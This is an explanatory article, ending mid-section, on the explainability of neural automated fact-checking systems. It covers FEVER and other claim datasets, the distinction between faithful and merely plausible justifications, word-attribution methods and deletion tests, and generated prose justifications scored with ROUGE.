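# Explainability of neural automated fact-checking and claim verification systems

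## How an automated fact-checker works and what it means to explain its verdict

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a statement is true by comparing it with other sources. Organisations such as PolitiFact do this by hand, and a single claim can take a professional several hours or days, as Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos note in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021). Most automated systems now rely on neural networks, programs that run on millions or billions of numerical weights adjusted during training instead of rules written by a person. The system takes in a claim (a statement that can be checked against evidence) and returns a verdict, a label such as supported, refuted or not enough information. Many systems also give a paragraph of reasons for the verdict.

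A justification tells the reader why the claim is true or false, given the evidence, while an explanation tells the reader why the system gave its verdict. Developers often present a justification as an explanation, and often nobody has checked whether it is one. This is acceptable for someone who only wants to know about the claim at hand, but not for someone deciding whether to rely on the system for the next thousand claims, because a system can be right about one claim for a reason that will fail on the others.

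### From a claim to a verdict

The first step, claim detection, takes a speech, a debate transcript or a stream of social media posts and produces a list of statements to check, sometimes in order of priority. Guo and colleagues give "over six million Americans had COVID-19 in January" as an example of a claim worth checking and "water is wet" as one that is not. Some researchers ask only whether a statement can be checked, which rules out "I woke up at 7 am today" because nobody could collect the evidence.

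Evidence retrieval then searches a collection, such as Wikipedia or the web, for passages relevant to the claim. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2024) illustrate the process in *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* with the claim that the director of the film *Legend* is English. For this claim, retrieval might return one passage naming Brian Helgeland as the director and another stating that he holds only US citizenship. Most systems treat such sources as reliable, so "supported" means that the claim agrees with the retrieved passages. Guo and colleagues therefore prefer "supported" to "true".

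The third stage, verdict prediction, takes the claim and the passages and returns a label, which should be "false" for the *Legend* claim. The fourth stage, justification production, takes the same inputs, often with the verdict, and returns reasons. These can be a sentence with the fact that the director is American, the passages with the decisive words highlighted, or a short chain of facts.

A wrong verdict can start at any of these points. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) replaced the passages that systems had retrieved with passages picked by human annotators, and accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. But systems can still reach wrong verdicts when they have the right evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a language model with 9 billion parameters small collections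 in which the right passages were easy to find. The system answered "not enough information" to 34 claims that had a definite answer, although the model's input contained the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the model declined to decide. In the other 18, it decided, but an automatic check on its reply overturned the decision.

The third stage does not produce reasons for its verdict. The network turns each word into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers, where each new number is a weighted combination of earlier ones put through a non-linear function. It then computes a score for each label, and the system chooses the label with the highest score. An engineer with access to the model can print every weight and intermediate number but cannot point to the ones that mean "the evidence contradicts the claim", because the same weights contribute to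 many verdicts and the effect of each depends on the others. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, Sun (2026) writes that because nobody can observe the decision process directly, researchers have to test explanations through proxies, which rest on different assumptions.

The order in which the system produces its verdict and its reasons also matters. Let x be the claim and evidence, y the verdict, and z the text of the reasons. A system that predicts first draws y from p(y | x) and then z from p(z | x, y). The text tends to agree with the verdict, even when the verdict is wrong, and cannot have influenced it because the text was written afterward. A system that explains first draws z from p(z | x) and then y from p(y | x, z), so the text can influence the verdict but does not necessarily do so. Eldifrawi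 and colleagues add two more arrangements. In one, separate processes produce the verdict and the justification, which makes errors easier to trace but lets the two contradict each other. In the other, a single model learns both tasks together.

Two surveys show how the field's idea of an explanation has changed. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*, listed ten systems that offered explanations. Six used attention, a component of the network that assigns a weight to each part of the input, and displayed the parts with the largest weights. Two derived the verdict from logical rules over a database of facts, and two wrote summaries. Most of the methods therefore extracted pieces of the input, and all of them explained single verdicts rather than the model's general behaviour. By 2024, Eldifrawi and colleagues found that free prose dominated recent work because readers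 understand it most easily. Their classification adds methods that break a claim into parts and check each in turn, and methods that prompt or retrain a large language model to write both the verdict and the reasons. The move to prose made explanations easier to read, but that is not evidence that they describe the model more accurately.

### FEVER and its score

The FEVER dataset (Fact Extraction and VERification), which contains 185,445 claims, shaped this research. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built it from the introductory sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. Annotators received a sentence from one of these pages and wrote claims that each contained a single piece of information. They then altered the claims in six ways: paraphrasing, negating, substituting a similar entity or relation, substituting a dissimilar one, making the claim more general, and making it more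 specific. Only some of these changes kept the claim true. Annotators who did not know the source sentence later labelled each claim as supported, refuted or not enough info, and for the first two labels they recorded the sentences that supported or refuted the claim.

FEVER's labelling rules required annotators to set aside their own knowledge of the world. If the claim was "Shakira is Canadian" and a sentence described Shakira as a Colombian singer, an annotator should choose "not enough info", since people can hold two citizenships. A FEVER verdict is therefore about what particular sentences establish, which is narrower than what most people mean by true or false.

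FEVER's second contribution was the FEVER score, which credits a system for a supported or refuted claim only if it gives the right label and returns at least one complete set of the annotated evidence. For example, the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA requires two sentences from different pages, one placing the riots in Los Angeles County and the other identifying that county as the most populous. A system that answers "supported" but returns only the first sentence gets no credit. Claims labeled "not enough info" need no evidence, so a system that always gave this answer would score 33.33% on the balanced test set.

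The baseline system of Thorne and colleagues labelled 50.91% of claims correctly, but its score fell to 31.87% when the evidence also had to be right. The gap had narrowed by the first public contest, where the winner had a label accuracy of 68.21% and a FEVER score of 64.21%, as reported in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018).

The FEVER score shows that a system found the right sentences, but not that it used them to reach its verdict. A system could have a good search component and a separate classifier that ignores the search results and guesses from the wording of the claim. It would receive full marks whenever the guess was right and the search succeeded. This is a practical concern because later work found wording in FEVER's claims that reveals the label.

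### Claims that people actually made

FEVER's claims are short and artificial. Other datasets collect claims that professional fact-checkers have already examined, and these datasets differ mainly in the evidence they include.

*Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, a dataset of 12,800 short political statements from PolitiFact, which rates truth on six levels from "pants-fire" to "true". LIAR records facts about the speaker and the setting but omits the evidence PolitiFact used, so a system has to judge a statement from its wording and who said it. Among earlier systems that used the wording alone and all six levels, the best accuracy cited in *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) is only 34.5%. Without the evidence, even a more accurate system could not give reasons that bear on whether a statement is true.

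*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) supplies evidence for 4,568 claims taken from the work of 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators broke each professional fact-check into questions, 2.6 per claim on average, and answered them from web pages, using a search tool restricted to pages published before the claim. A new annotator, who had not seen the original article, then wrote a verdict and a justification from the questions and answers alone. If the two annotators' verdicts disagreed, the claim went through annotation again, and it was removed from the dataset if the verdicts disagreed a second time. A fourth verdict label covers conflicting evidence and cherry-picking, where a claim is technically true but misleads by omission.

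Like FEVER, AVeriTeC credits a verdict only when the evidence is good enough, though on the open web a system's evidence can only be matched approximately to the annotators'. The task is hard, and in the 2025 contest the winning system scored 0.33 and the runner-up 0.27, according to *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025). Those scores understate what is possible because the rules allowed only openly available models and, as *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) describes, less than a minute per claim.

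People wrote AVeriTeC's justifications, which show how a careful person gets from the evidence to a verdict. A system trained to imitate them learns to write what such a person would write, but that text may not describe how the system reached its own verdict.

The fourth dataset, DRUID, is meant to reflect the noisy evidence that a search engine returns. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 1,329 claims from seven fact-checking sources with up to five pieces of evidence, for 5,490 pairs in all. One piece is the fact-checker's own summary. The rest come from the top Google and Bing results, which software cut into paragraphs and ranked by relevance. Half of the automatically retrieved pieces took no clear stance on the claim or were not sufficient to settle it. FEVER's annotators, by contrast,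 looked for sentences that settled the claim.

Fact-checking systems that do well on one kind of data tend to do poorly on another. Of the systems Usmanova and colleagues tested, the one that did best on expert-written scientific claims had a macro-F1 score of 0.70 on those claims but about 0.31 on climate claims from social media. Macro-F1 gives every label equal weight.

### Four qualities of an explanation

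Researchers judge explanations by several standards, and an explanation can meet some while failing others. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the process that produced the verdict. Grounding is whether the evidence supports the statements in the explanation. Plausibility is how clear and convincing the explanation seems to a human reader, and utility is whether it helps that reader make better decisions. However, some papers use "faithfulness" to mean grounding, and *REFLEX* (2025) separates two senses of the word, one of which concerns consistency with the model's input text.

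Suppose a system receives the claim that the Harrow Street bridge has never closed to traffic. It retrieves the city's engineering log, returns "refuted", and adds that, according to the log, the bridge closed for eleven weeks in 2009. This justification is true and convincing, and the log supports it. But if the network had learned in training that claims containing "never" are usually false, and this alone determined the verdict, the system would still return "refuted" when given an article about a football club instead of the log. It would also return "refuted", this time wrongly, when given a log that shows the bridge open every day. A pattern that predicts the right verdict in the data without any check against evidence is called a shortcut. The justification describes the bridge's history accurately but does not reveal that the system relied on a shortcut.

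The explanation was useful to a reader who cared about the bridge. But because it taught that reader to trust the system, they will be worse off when the system gets the next true claim containing "never" wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers must keep these standards apart, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. For example, a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believe that the attached reasons are the model's own. The paper also shows why utility is not evidence of faithfulness. A system could highlight random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would do better with these highlights because they would learn to distrust the odd-looking ones, but the highlights would not show what drove any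 decision. Asking readers whether an explanation seems faithful does not help either, since anyone who could tell would already understand the model. Because any explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of requiring complete faithfulness.

A model's written reasoning can also contradict its verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity. The system retrieved the sentence that contradicts this claim, and the model's reasoning correctly concluded that the claim was refuted, but the model entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic check then found no supporting passage for that verdict and changed it to "not enough information", which did not match the reasoning either.

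### The windmill claim

One claim from DRUID shows how much a good justification can leave open about its source. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, used it in an experiment with readers. The claim is that a windmill could spin until it falls apart and never repay the energy spent on building it. The system had two pieces of evidence:

- The first comes from a fact-check of a social media meme that attributed the idea to the Canadian author and professor Thomas Homer-Dixon. It opens with the word "No". The meme, it continues, left out the part of the quotation which explains that a badly placed windmill may never pay back its energy, while one on a good site could do so in three years or less.
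- The second is a single sentence that begins "Factually Inaccurate". It adds that analysis of the energy used to produce wind turbines does not show it to be greater than the electricity they generate over their working life.

The model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter language model whose weights anyone can download. It returned False with 31% certainty, and Warren and colleagues count the verdict as correct. The justification makes three points: the meme misrepresents the quotation, a well-placed windmill repays its energy within three years, and the second passage confirms that turbines produce more energy than it takes to build them.

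The justification reads well, and its grounding is good though imperfect. The second passage states only that analysis does not show the opposite, which is weaker than a confirmation. The word "could" is a larger problem. According to the first passage, a badly placed windmill may never generate as much energy as was used to build it, so the evidence supports the claim if we read it literally. The False verdict depends on reading the claim as one about all windmills. That may well be what the meme was meant to make people believe, but the justification does not mention this choice of reading.

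The explanation may not faithfully describe how the model reached its verdict. Its opening, which introduces a list of whatever in the two passages had "the most impact" on the verdict, is a formula rather than a report of a measurement. Warren and colleagues put nearly the same words into the worked examples in the prompt, and edited the explanations where necessary so that every one of this type began the same way. The prompt also asked for the verdict first and the reasons second. Because a language model generates text from left to right, it had already written "False" when it began the reasons.

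The reasons might still correctly describe what produced the verdict, but there are other possibilities. The model may have copied another fact-checker's verdict from the words "No" and "Factually Inaccurate". It may have used parametric knowledge, meaning what it stored in its weights during training, which could include the energy balance of wind turbines or even this meme. Or it may have reacted to the word "never", like the system in the bridge example. These possibilities lead to different predictions. If the model copied the other fact-checker's verdict, deleting those opening words should change or at least weaken its answer. If stored knowledge was enough, the answer should remain False after both passages are removed. If the model reacted to "never", rewording the claim without that word should shift the verdict even though the evidence stays the same.

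## Highlighting the words and sentences behind a verdict

A highlight explanation marks the words or sentences in the input that most influenced a verdict. For the windmill claim, it could help show how the model reached its verdict. The highlight should fall on "No" and "Factually Inaccurate" if the model copied another fact-checker's conclusion, and on the statement that a windmill on a good site could repay its energy within three years if it weighed the evidence. To make a highlight, software gives every input word an attribution score, a number for how much the word contributed to the verdict, and colours the words with the highest scores. The five main ways to compute these scores can give contradictory results for the same input.

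### Five ways to score a word

Deletion (also called occlusion or feature ablation) replaces one word with a blank and measures how far the network's score for its verdict falls:

deletion score of word i = f(x) − f(x with word i replaced by a blank)

Here x is the claim and evidence, and f(x) is the network's score for the verdict it gave. If replacing "No" with a blank lowered the score for "False" from 4.0 to 1.5, the deletion score of "No" would be 2.5. The method needs one extra run of the network per word, but no access to its weights. It assumes that removing a word on its own reveals that word's influence, which fails when the evidence is redundant. For example, if "No" and "Factually Inaccurate" are each enough to produce the verdict, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so both get a deletion score of zero even though no other words mattered.

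Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, deal with this by removing words in every possible combination. The score of word i is its average contribution over all sets S of the other words:

Shapley value of word i = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The first bracket is a weight that makes every order of adding the n words count equally. If each of the two phrases is treated as one unit, and f is 1 when at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise, then "No" adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.5, as is that of "Factually Inaccurate". An input of only 30 words has over a billion subsets, so practical versions use a sample. Most of those subsets are also fragments that nobody would write, and the method assumes that the network's scores for them are meaningful.

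LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deletes random sets of words too, but then fits a simple model to the results:

f ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing. The fitted weights w₁ to wₙ are the attribution scores. This assumes that the network behaves roughly like a weighted sum for inputs close to the original. The assumption is doubtful in fact-checking, since the effect of "three years" in the evidence depends on whether the claim says "never".

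Gradient methods leave the words in place. The gradient measures how fast the verdict's score would change if the numbers that represent a word changed slightly. But a slight change can be a poor guide to the loss of a whole word. Integrated gradients therefore takes the average gradient at several points on a straight line from an all-blank input to the real one:

integrated-gradients score of word i = (eᵢ − bᵢ) · average gradient along the line

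where eᵢ is the list of numbers for the word and bᵢ the list for the blank. The calculation is fast but requires access to the network's internals. It also assumes that the chosen blank is neutral and that the points along the line, which correspond to no actual words, are informative about the actual ones.

Attention weights require almost no extra computation, because the network already calculates them for every prediction. Using them to score words assumes that a word with a large weight had a large influence on the prediction, which researchers have debated since 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace reported that very different weights could often yield the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one requires of an explanation. In *ERASER*,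 a benchmark for highlights, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) concluded that attention weights are not, in general, faithful explanations. They think this is probably because earlier layers have already mixed each word's representation with those of other words. A large weight on "windmill" may then reflect information from elsewhere in the sentence.

### Matches between the claim and the evidence

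A fact-checking verdict depends on whether a phrase in the claim matches or contradicts a phrase in the evidence. Scoring each word separately does not show which phrase in the claim corresponds to which phrase in the evidence. Such scores suit film reviews, where a word like "dazzling" is praise in almost any context.

Sun illustrates the problem with FEVER's claim about the Rodney King riots. Highlighting single words might mark "Rodney", "California" and "USA", leaving the reader to guess how they fit together. Highlighting word pairs might link "USA" in the claim to "California" in the evidence. Highlighting spans, which are runs of neighbouring words, might link "the most populous county in the USA" to "Los Angeles County", the match the verdict should rest on.

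Most methods for scoring pairs of words adapt a method for scoring single words. The bivariate Shapley method, for instance, scores word i given word j by running the Shapley sum only over sets that contain j. It then swaps i and j, repeats the calculation, and averages the two scores. Attention already assigns a weight between any two words, so that weight can be used directly as a pair score.

To get from pairs to spans, Sagnik Ray Choudhury and colleagues treat the words as points in a network, with a link between each claim word and each evidence word as strong as their pair score. The Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in networks, then looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links to the rest. Neighbouring claim words in a group form one span and neighbouring evidence words form the other, and the score of the span pair is the average of its word-pair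 scores. (A later method turns such span pairs into text about why a system is uncertain.)

### Testing a highlight by removing it

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two tests that work on highlights from any method. Let m(x) be the model's confidence in its verdict on the full input, and let r be the highlighted words.

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model predicts "refuted" with confidence 0.90 on the full input, 0.35 without the highlighted words and 0.85 with those words alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, so the model depended heavily on the highlighted words. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so those words were nearly enough by themselves. A lower sufficiency score is better, despite the metric's name.

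These tests could have exposed the system that returned "refuted" for the Harrow Street bridge because the claim contained "never". If the system had highlighted the engineering log, removing the log would not have changed its confidence, so comprehensiveness would have been zero. A highlight on "never" would have scored well on both tests, and a reader could have seen from it that the system had not checked the claim against any evidence.

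A low comprehensiveness score does not always mean the highlight is wrong. If a newspaper article in the evidence also reported the closure, a sound system would stay confident without the log, because the article would be enough. The highlight would be correct but incomplete. The scores also depend on how many words the highlight includes, so researchers usually average them over several highlight sizes. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, keep 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words for sufficiency and remove the same shares for comprehensiveness.

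### The objection to deleting words

Deleting words produces broken text unlike anything in the model's training data. Sara Hooker and colleagues argued that when performance drops on such text, nobody can tell whether the missing information or the strangeness of the input caused the drop. This problem could undermine the two tests as well as the deletion, Shapley and LIME scores, which are computed from the same kind of broken text.

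Hase and colleagues dispute this form of the argument because, for a single trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the prediction to change. They worry instead that the model never learned how to respond to a blank. For example, if a network is trained to classify single words as positive or negative, each deletion score compares its output for a word with its output for a blank, which it never saw in training. The output for the blank depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers from which training began. The resulting highlight therefore partly reflects chance, although readers expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

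Their remedy is to add a copy of every training example with most of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. Across six datasets, including FEVER, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average and made the models much more robust to missing words. The method has two drawbacks for fact-checking. The explanation applies to the retrained model, so it doesn't help someone who has to judge a system already in use. And a claim stripped of its evidence should get "not enough information", so keeping the old label trains the network to guess the verdict from fragments, which is how shortcuts arise.

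Other researchers fill the gap left by a removed word with plausible substitutes and average the results, or weaken the word's numerical representation instead of removing it. Hooker and colleagues retrain the model on inputs without the highlighted words. This can assess a highlighting method over a whole dataset, but not the explanation of a single verdict.

The scores can also rise without any improvement in the highlights. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that exploits the difference between full and cut-down inputs. On a dataset of medical trial reports, it raised the comprehensiveness of attention highlights from 0.13 to 0.61, and that of randomly chosen highlights from 0.05 to 0.65, while the F1 score of the predictions stayed at 58.2. A developer who selects models by their comprehensiveness may therefore unintentionally choose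 one that merely reacts strongly to text with words removed.

### Which method works best

The first broad comparison came from Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They tested deletion, sampled Shapley values, LIME and three gradient methods on three types of network, using film reviews, tweets and e-SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. None of this was fact-checking, although e-SNLI is close to it. They measured five properties:

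- agreement with the words that people had marked
- how well the scores predict the model's confidence
- the loss of performance as the top-scoring words disappear
- whether models that process an input similarly get similar highlights for it
- whether inputs that one model processes similarly get similar highlights

Gradient methods came first or second for every combination of network and dataset, and deletion did worst overall. On e-SNLI with BERT, the most modern of the three networks, the average over the five properties (from 0 to 1) was 0.81 for LIME, 0.80 for the best gradient method, 0.52 for deletion and 0.20 for random scores. On film reviews, deletion did worse than random scores, at 0.32 against 0.52. Small technical choices mattered as much as the method. The best gradient method on e-SNLI fell from 0.80 to 0.36 when Atanasova and colleagues averaged the numbers for each word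 instead of taking their overall magnitude.

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared highlights of single words, word pairs and span pairs on two datasets, including FEVER. They used two small networks and three scoring methods on each dataset, making twelve comparisons for each property. They allowed each kind of highlight the same number of distinct words, because a span pair contains more words than a single-word highlight.

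Single words had the best comprehensiveness in seven of the twelve comparisons and word pairs in the other five. Span pairs never came first, probably because they include words that make a phrase readable but do not affect the verdict. On sufficiency, span pairs were best in seven comparisons and single words in three, but on FEVER neither kind of pair clearly beat a random selection. Sun and colleagues also trained a second network to predict the first one's verdicts with the help of highlights. Span pairs were best in nine of these comparisons and improved the predictions by up to 7.9 F1 points. The second network stood in for a human reader, so this is only indirect evidence that these highlights would help people.

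Span pairs also agreed better with the words that human annotators marked. On FEVER, with BERT and gradient scores, agreement was 72% for span pairs and 61% for single words. But randomly chosen span pairs reached 67.5%, so much of the advantage comes from marking phrases at all rather than from choosing the right ones. The highlights that best matched human annotations therefore did not capture the most of what the model used.

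### A test with a known answer

In these comparisons, nobody knew what the model had relied on. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, created cases where this is known. They first asked a language model a question without evidence to find out what answer it had stored in its weights. They then gave it a passage with a different answer, such as one stating that Newport County A.F.C., a Welsh football club, has its headquarters in Ankara. If the model answered "Newport" without the passage and "Ankara" with it, it must have used the passage, and a good highlight should show that.

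They ran this test on four datasets and five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using deletion, integrated gradients, attention and a new method, MechLight. MechLight finds the attention head (one of many parallel attention components) that contributed most to the model choosing its answer over the rival answer, and displays that head's weights.

With one conflicting passage, the five highest deletion scores typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty over whether the answer came from the passage or from memory. MechLight removed about 17%, and integrated gradients and attention about 9%. Even the best methods leave a reader mostly unsure whether the model used the evidence, partly because a display that always colours the top five words does so even when the evidence played no part in the answer.

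When there were two passages, every method was biased towards one position, at least in long texts. Deletion and integrated gradients favoured the later passage and the attention-based methods favoured the earlier one, even when Sun and colleagues swapped the passages. Accuracy also fell as passages grew longer, which is a problem for systems that read whole web pages. The researchers inspected failures in which the model had copied its answer from the passage but the answer was not among the top five words. In the datasets with short passages, about a third of the highlighted words in these failures were punctuation or words like "the".

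The results also cast doubt on the deletion tests. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with one conflicting passage, attention had the best comprehensiveness of the four methods on both datasets where Sun and colleagues measured it. Yet attention was among the worst at revealing whether models had used the passage. A highlight can therefore pass the standard test of faithfulness without showing whether the model used a passage, which is what a user of a fact-checker would most want to know.

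Deletion was the weakest method in 2020 and one of the two best here, while gradients ranked high in 2020 and low here. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different gradient methods, networks and measures, but a developer cannot assume that a published ranking will hold for another system. The newer test also covers fact-checking only partly. Its answers are words that appear in the passage, whereas the word "refuted" usually does not appear in the evidence. The test also works only when memory and evidence disagree. They may well agree on the windmill claim, and no comparable test exists for that case.

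### Scoring whole pieces of evidence

Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, apply LIME and Shapley values to whole sentences, table cells or question–answer pairs. They keep the claim fixed, run the system on many different subsets of the evidence, and split its output into parts:

prediction ≈ contribution of evidence 1 + … + contribution of evidence n + intercept

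The intercept is whatever the evidence does not account for. It includes both the effect of the claim's wording and any general bias of the model toward one verdict, so a large intercept does not prove that the claim alone determined the verdict. Removing whole sentences also leaves readable text, which weakens the objection about broken inputs. The windmill claim has two passages, so there are only four subsets to run, including the one with no evidence.

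Bussotti and colleagues studied three systems in this way on four datasets, after adding irrelevant material to the evidence. One system was RoBERTa, a network they trained for the task. On a dataset of Wikipedia claims, its "refuted" verdicts came mostly from the relevant evidence. For "supported" verdicts, only the intercept clearly differed from zero, which suggests that the network outputs "supported" whenever it detects nothing that refutes the claim. On AVeriTeC's real-world claims, the intercept dominated for every verdict.

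For the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1, the evidence appeared to matter more. Bussotti and colleagues treat this result as a rough indication because cost limited the analysis to 100 runs per explanation, against 500 for the smaller networks. They did not run it on two commercial models, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because each explanation would take hundreds of paid requests. Instead, they asked these models to list the useful evidence. Claude's lists separated relevant from irrelevant material most accurately on four of the five dataset versions, but a correct list does not show that the listed evidence produced the verdict.

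The attribution scores have a similar problem, because Bussotti and colleagues also judged them by whether they picked out the evidence that human annotators considered relevant. If a system relied on an irrelevant sentence, a faithful explanation would point to that sentence and be rated lower. Scores for whole passages are also coarse. A high score for the first windmill passage would show that the passage mattered, but not whether the model had used the figure of three years or only the word "No".

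## Writing a justification in prose

A highlight on "Factually Inaccurate" in the windmill evidence leaves readers to work out how the phrase bears on the claim, whereas a justification in prose explains the connection. However, prose is less closely tied to the model, because a text generator can write a fluent account of the evidence without access to how the classifier reached its verdict. For each method, it therefore matters what the generator works from and whether its text could have influenced the verdict.

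### Picking sentences from a journalist's article

In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) made the first attempt to generate justifications automatically. They used PolitiFact statements, each accompanied by an article (39 sentences on average) that ends in a summary of about four sentences. They removed the summary and trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to approximate it by picking four sentences from the rest of the article. Since journalists rarely copy their summaries word for word from the article, the researchers trained the model to pick the four sentences that together shared the most word pairs with the summary.

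One version of the network also predicts the verdict on PolitiFact's six-level scale. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two errors:

joint loss = 0.9 × error in picking sentences + 0.1 × error in the verdict

The two tasks share part of the network but have separate output layers. The verdict layer uses the network's representation of the whole article, not the four chosen sentences, so selecting four different sentences would not change the verdict. Sharing part of the network makes the chosen sentences more likely to contain what the verdict depended on, but does not guarantee it.

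Joint training raised the macro-F1 of the verdicts only from 0.313 to 0.323, but it improved the justifications more clearly. Annotators saw a claim with one justification and judged whether the claim was true or false. Both annotators were correct for 30% of the joint model's justifications and 24% of those from a model trained only to pick sentences. The figure was only 40% for the journalists' own summaries, so the task was hard even with a good justification.

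A bigger problem is that the input article exists only after a person has checked the claim, which is why Guo and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic. The article's author also knew the verdict, so the system condenses the journalist's reasons and adds little reasoning of its own. According to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), Zeng and Gao's later system JustiLM instead writes from retrieved documents and uses the finished article only as an extra training signal.

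### New summaries of health claims

Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, moved from extracting sentences to generating new ones because they expected lay readers to struggle with extracts full of medical terms. Their dataset, PUBHEALTH, has 11,832 claims labelled true, false, mixture or unproven, each with a journalist's text as the reference explanation. The claims come from fact-checking sites, a site that reviewed health news, and the news agencies AP and Reuters. Kotonya and Toni assumed that the agencies' headlines were true, and these make up about two thirds of the true claims. A classifier could label many of them correctly just by recognising the agencies' headline style.

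Their system has two separate networks. The classifier takes the claim and the five article sentences most similar to it, and its best version labelled 70% of claims correctly. The summariser takes the claim and the entire article, but not the verdict. Neither output can affect the other, and the summary may rest on a passage that the classifier was not given.

Some of the summaries were poor. One claim was that under Obamacare, Medicare would cover hospital patients aged 76 and older only if their primary care physician had admitted them. The summariser trained on health claims generated the irrelevant statement that the law does not require Medicare to admit patients "after paying the Part B deductible".

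To measure such failures, Kotonya and Toni defined three kinds of coherence. Let C be the claim and e₁ to eₙ the sentences of the explanation:

- strong global coherence: every eᵢ entails C
- weak global coherence: no eᵢ entails the negation of C
- local coherence: no eᵢ entails the negation of any eⱼ

Strong global coherence is an odd requirement, because an explanation fails it if any sentence gives background or refutes a false claim. For weak coherence, Kotonya and Toni treat a contradiction as neutral when the claim is false. They had five people judge explanations for 25 claims, and ran three programs trained to detect entailment on the whole test set. People found 77% of the journalists' explanations strongly coherent, while the programs classified only 1 to 9% that way.

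Kotonya and Toni conclude that the programs are a reliable substitute for people on the other two properties, but their results for weak coherence do not support this well. People judged that 89% of the texts from a summariser trained on other topics avoided contradicting the claim, against 77% for the one trained on health claims. Each of the three programs scored the two summarisers within one percentage point of each other, so they missed the difference that people saw, though 25 claims are too few to be sure that the people were right.

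None of these tests compares the explanation with the evidence. A summariser could invent a study that refutes a false claim, describe it consistently, and still pass the tests for both weak and local coherence.

### What an overlap score measures

Both of these projects also scored their texts with ROUGE, a family of measures borrowed from research on summarisation. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words that a generated text shares with a reference text:

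ROUGE-2 F1 = 2 × shared pairs / (pairs in generated text + pairs in reference)

Suppose a journalist wrote "The bridge closed for eleven weeks in 2009", which has seven pairs of adjacent words. The sentence "The bridge never closed for eleven weeks in 2009" has eight, six of which match, so it scores 2 × 6 / (8 + 7) = 0.80 although it states the opposite. "Engineers kept traffic off it for almost three months that year" is roughly right but scores zero. The formula compares the text only with one journalist's wording. It uses neither the evidence nor the model's verdict, so it cannot measure whether the evidence supports the text or whether the text describes how the model decided.

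That likeness includes style. In *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations* (2023), a language model trained on several datasets together kept their styles distinct and scored about as well as models trained on one dataset each. A model may score well in large part because it has learned how a particular outlet phrases its verdicts.

The PolitiFact experiment shows the opposite error. A politician had said that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. The journalist's summary, as the dataset records it, mostly repeats the statement, and so did the output of the model trained only to pick sentences. The joint model picked a sentence giving the number of cancelled modifications, 699,924, which a reader needs to check the claim, but it got a lower ROUGE score. Over the whole test set, the joint model also scored slightly lower (12.9 against 13.5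 on ROUGE-2), while annotators ranked its texts somewhat higher overall. The lower ROUGE scores are not evidence that the joint model was worse, and the ranking is only weak evidence that it was better, because the annotators agreed poorly with one another.

### Asking a language model to defend a verdict

Large language models can write justifications without being trained on journalists' summaries. *Tell Me Why* (2024) describes prompting them to explain PUBHEALTH claims, given a summary of the relevant context. Developers often include the verdict in the prompt. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), the model receives the claim, the verdict and evidence extracted from a fact-check, and is asked to write a justification consistent with the verdict.

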